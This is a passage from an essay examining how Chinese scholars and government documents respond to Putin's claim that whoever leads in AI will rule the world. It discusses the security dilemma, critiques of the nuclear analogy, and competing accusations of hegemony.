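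The security dilemma is also difficult to apply to Putin's remark because it assumes that both sides mainly want to be safe. If a country really wants to rule the world, its neighbours' fear is justified, not a tragic misunderstanding. Putin's full remarks, which include a warning about monopoly, fit the security dilemma fairly well, but the famous sentence does not when read alone as a statement of ambition.

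### Two warnings against simple comparisons

Two articles in the same 2025 issue of Peking University's *Journal of International Studies* (国际政治研究) question the framework in which the quotation usually appears, though neither abstract mentions Putin.

Qi Haotian (2025), an associate professor at the university, argues in *超越二元论* ("Beyond dualism") that relations between countries over AI can't be sorted simply into competition and cooperation. He asks how serious a risk is and how easily people can identify it. Military systems and critical infrastructure tend to carry high risks, and commercial uses lower ones. Technical faults are relatively easy to identify, while complex interactions and long-term indirect effects are not. He uses these two properties to derive four kinds of relationship: regulation and prevention, joint development, racing and confrontation, and cautious separation.

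Two countries can therefore race to build language models while cooperating on nuclear risks. Putin's remark does not account for this because he spoke of AI as one field with one leader. Qi adds that countries may disagree about how serious a risk is, which makes some more willing to cooperate than others.

In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Escaping the trap of the nuclear analogy"), Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, criticise two mistakes in comparing AI to nuclear technology. The first is to assume that the two are alike because both are disruptive, which overlooks how differently they work. The second is to treat China and the United States as a new version of the Cold War superpowers, which leaves out every other country and organisation that matters.

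Putin has compared AI to nuclear technology at least twice, in 2017 when he promised to share AI as Russia shares nuclear technology, and in 2023 when he recalled the Soviet programmes. The comparison works reasonably well as a statement about priorities but is a much less reliable guide to who will dominate. Zhu and colleagues point out that nuclear weapons showed their power as soon as they existed, whereas AI has to be combined with networks, robots or missiles before it can transform a battlefield.

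### Who wants to rule?

Chinese authors generally attribute the wish to dominate to other countries. Huang writes that intelligent weapons will encourage Western countries to spread their liberal order by force, and that the United States will use them to contain China. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao write in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* ("The impact of AI in American armaments on China–US strategic stability", 2025) that the United States is adopting military AI to preserve its global military superiority and hegemony. Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao write in *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响* ("The trend towards AI in American military strategy and its effects", 2024) that they expect American changes to push other countries to make changes too.

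Several of these authors want China to become stronger, but none says that it should lead in AI so that it can rule the world. Ding and Jiang urge China to greatly improve its ability to fight with intelligent weapons and to promote global rules for them. Huang wants China to make itself as strong as possible and to take a leading role in arms control. He also warns that developing countries could come to see China as a new colonial power if it fails to share the benefits of its AI. Cai uses the 谁…谁就… pattern again when she writes that whoever sets AI's ethical norms, data protocols and safety standards will have the main say over the world's technology.

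An American official would probably doubt these assurances, just as Chinese scholars distrust American claims to be defending democracy. Each side describes its own effort to lead in AI as defensive and the other's as a bid for supremacy.

Chinese government documents discuss AI in very different terms from Putin's remark. The State Council's "AI+" guidelines of August 2025 call for AI throughout science, industry, consumption, public services and government. They also describe AI as an international public good and support a central role for the United Nations in governing it. According to Zhu, China's disarmament ambassador submitted a position paper on military AI to a UN conference in December 2021. The paper says countries should not use the technology to pursue hegemony. The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposes using technological monopolies to hold back other countries.

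Such language is diplomatic and easy to offer, and China is also making a national effort to get ahead in AI. *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践* ("China's proposals and strategic practice in advancing global AI security governance"), a favourable account of China's approach by Liu Shiqiang and Xu Huiyuan (2025), lists the faster development of China's own AI first among the things the country is doing.

Beijing's official position on AI monopoly, though, is close to Putin's. GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's "AI monopoly"* reported his later warning that the West must not be allowed to monopolise AI, along with his promise of a more ambitious Russian strategy. The warning expands on his 2017 comments about monopoly, which Huang left out.
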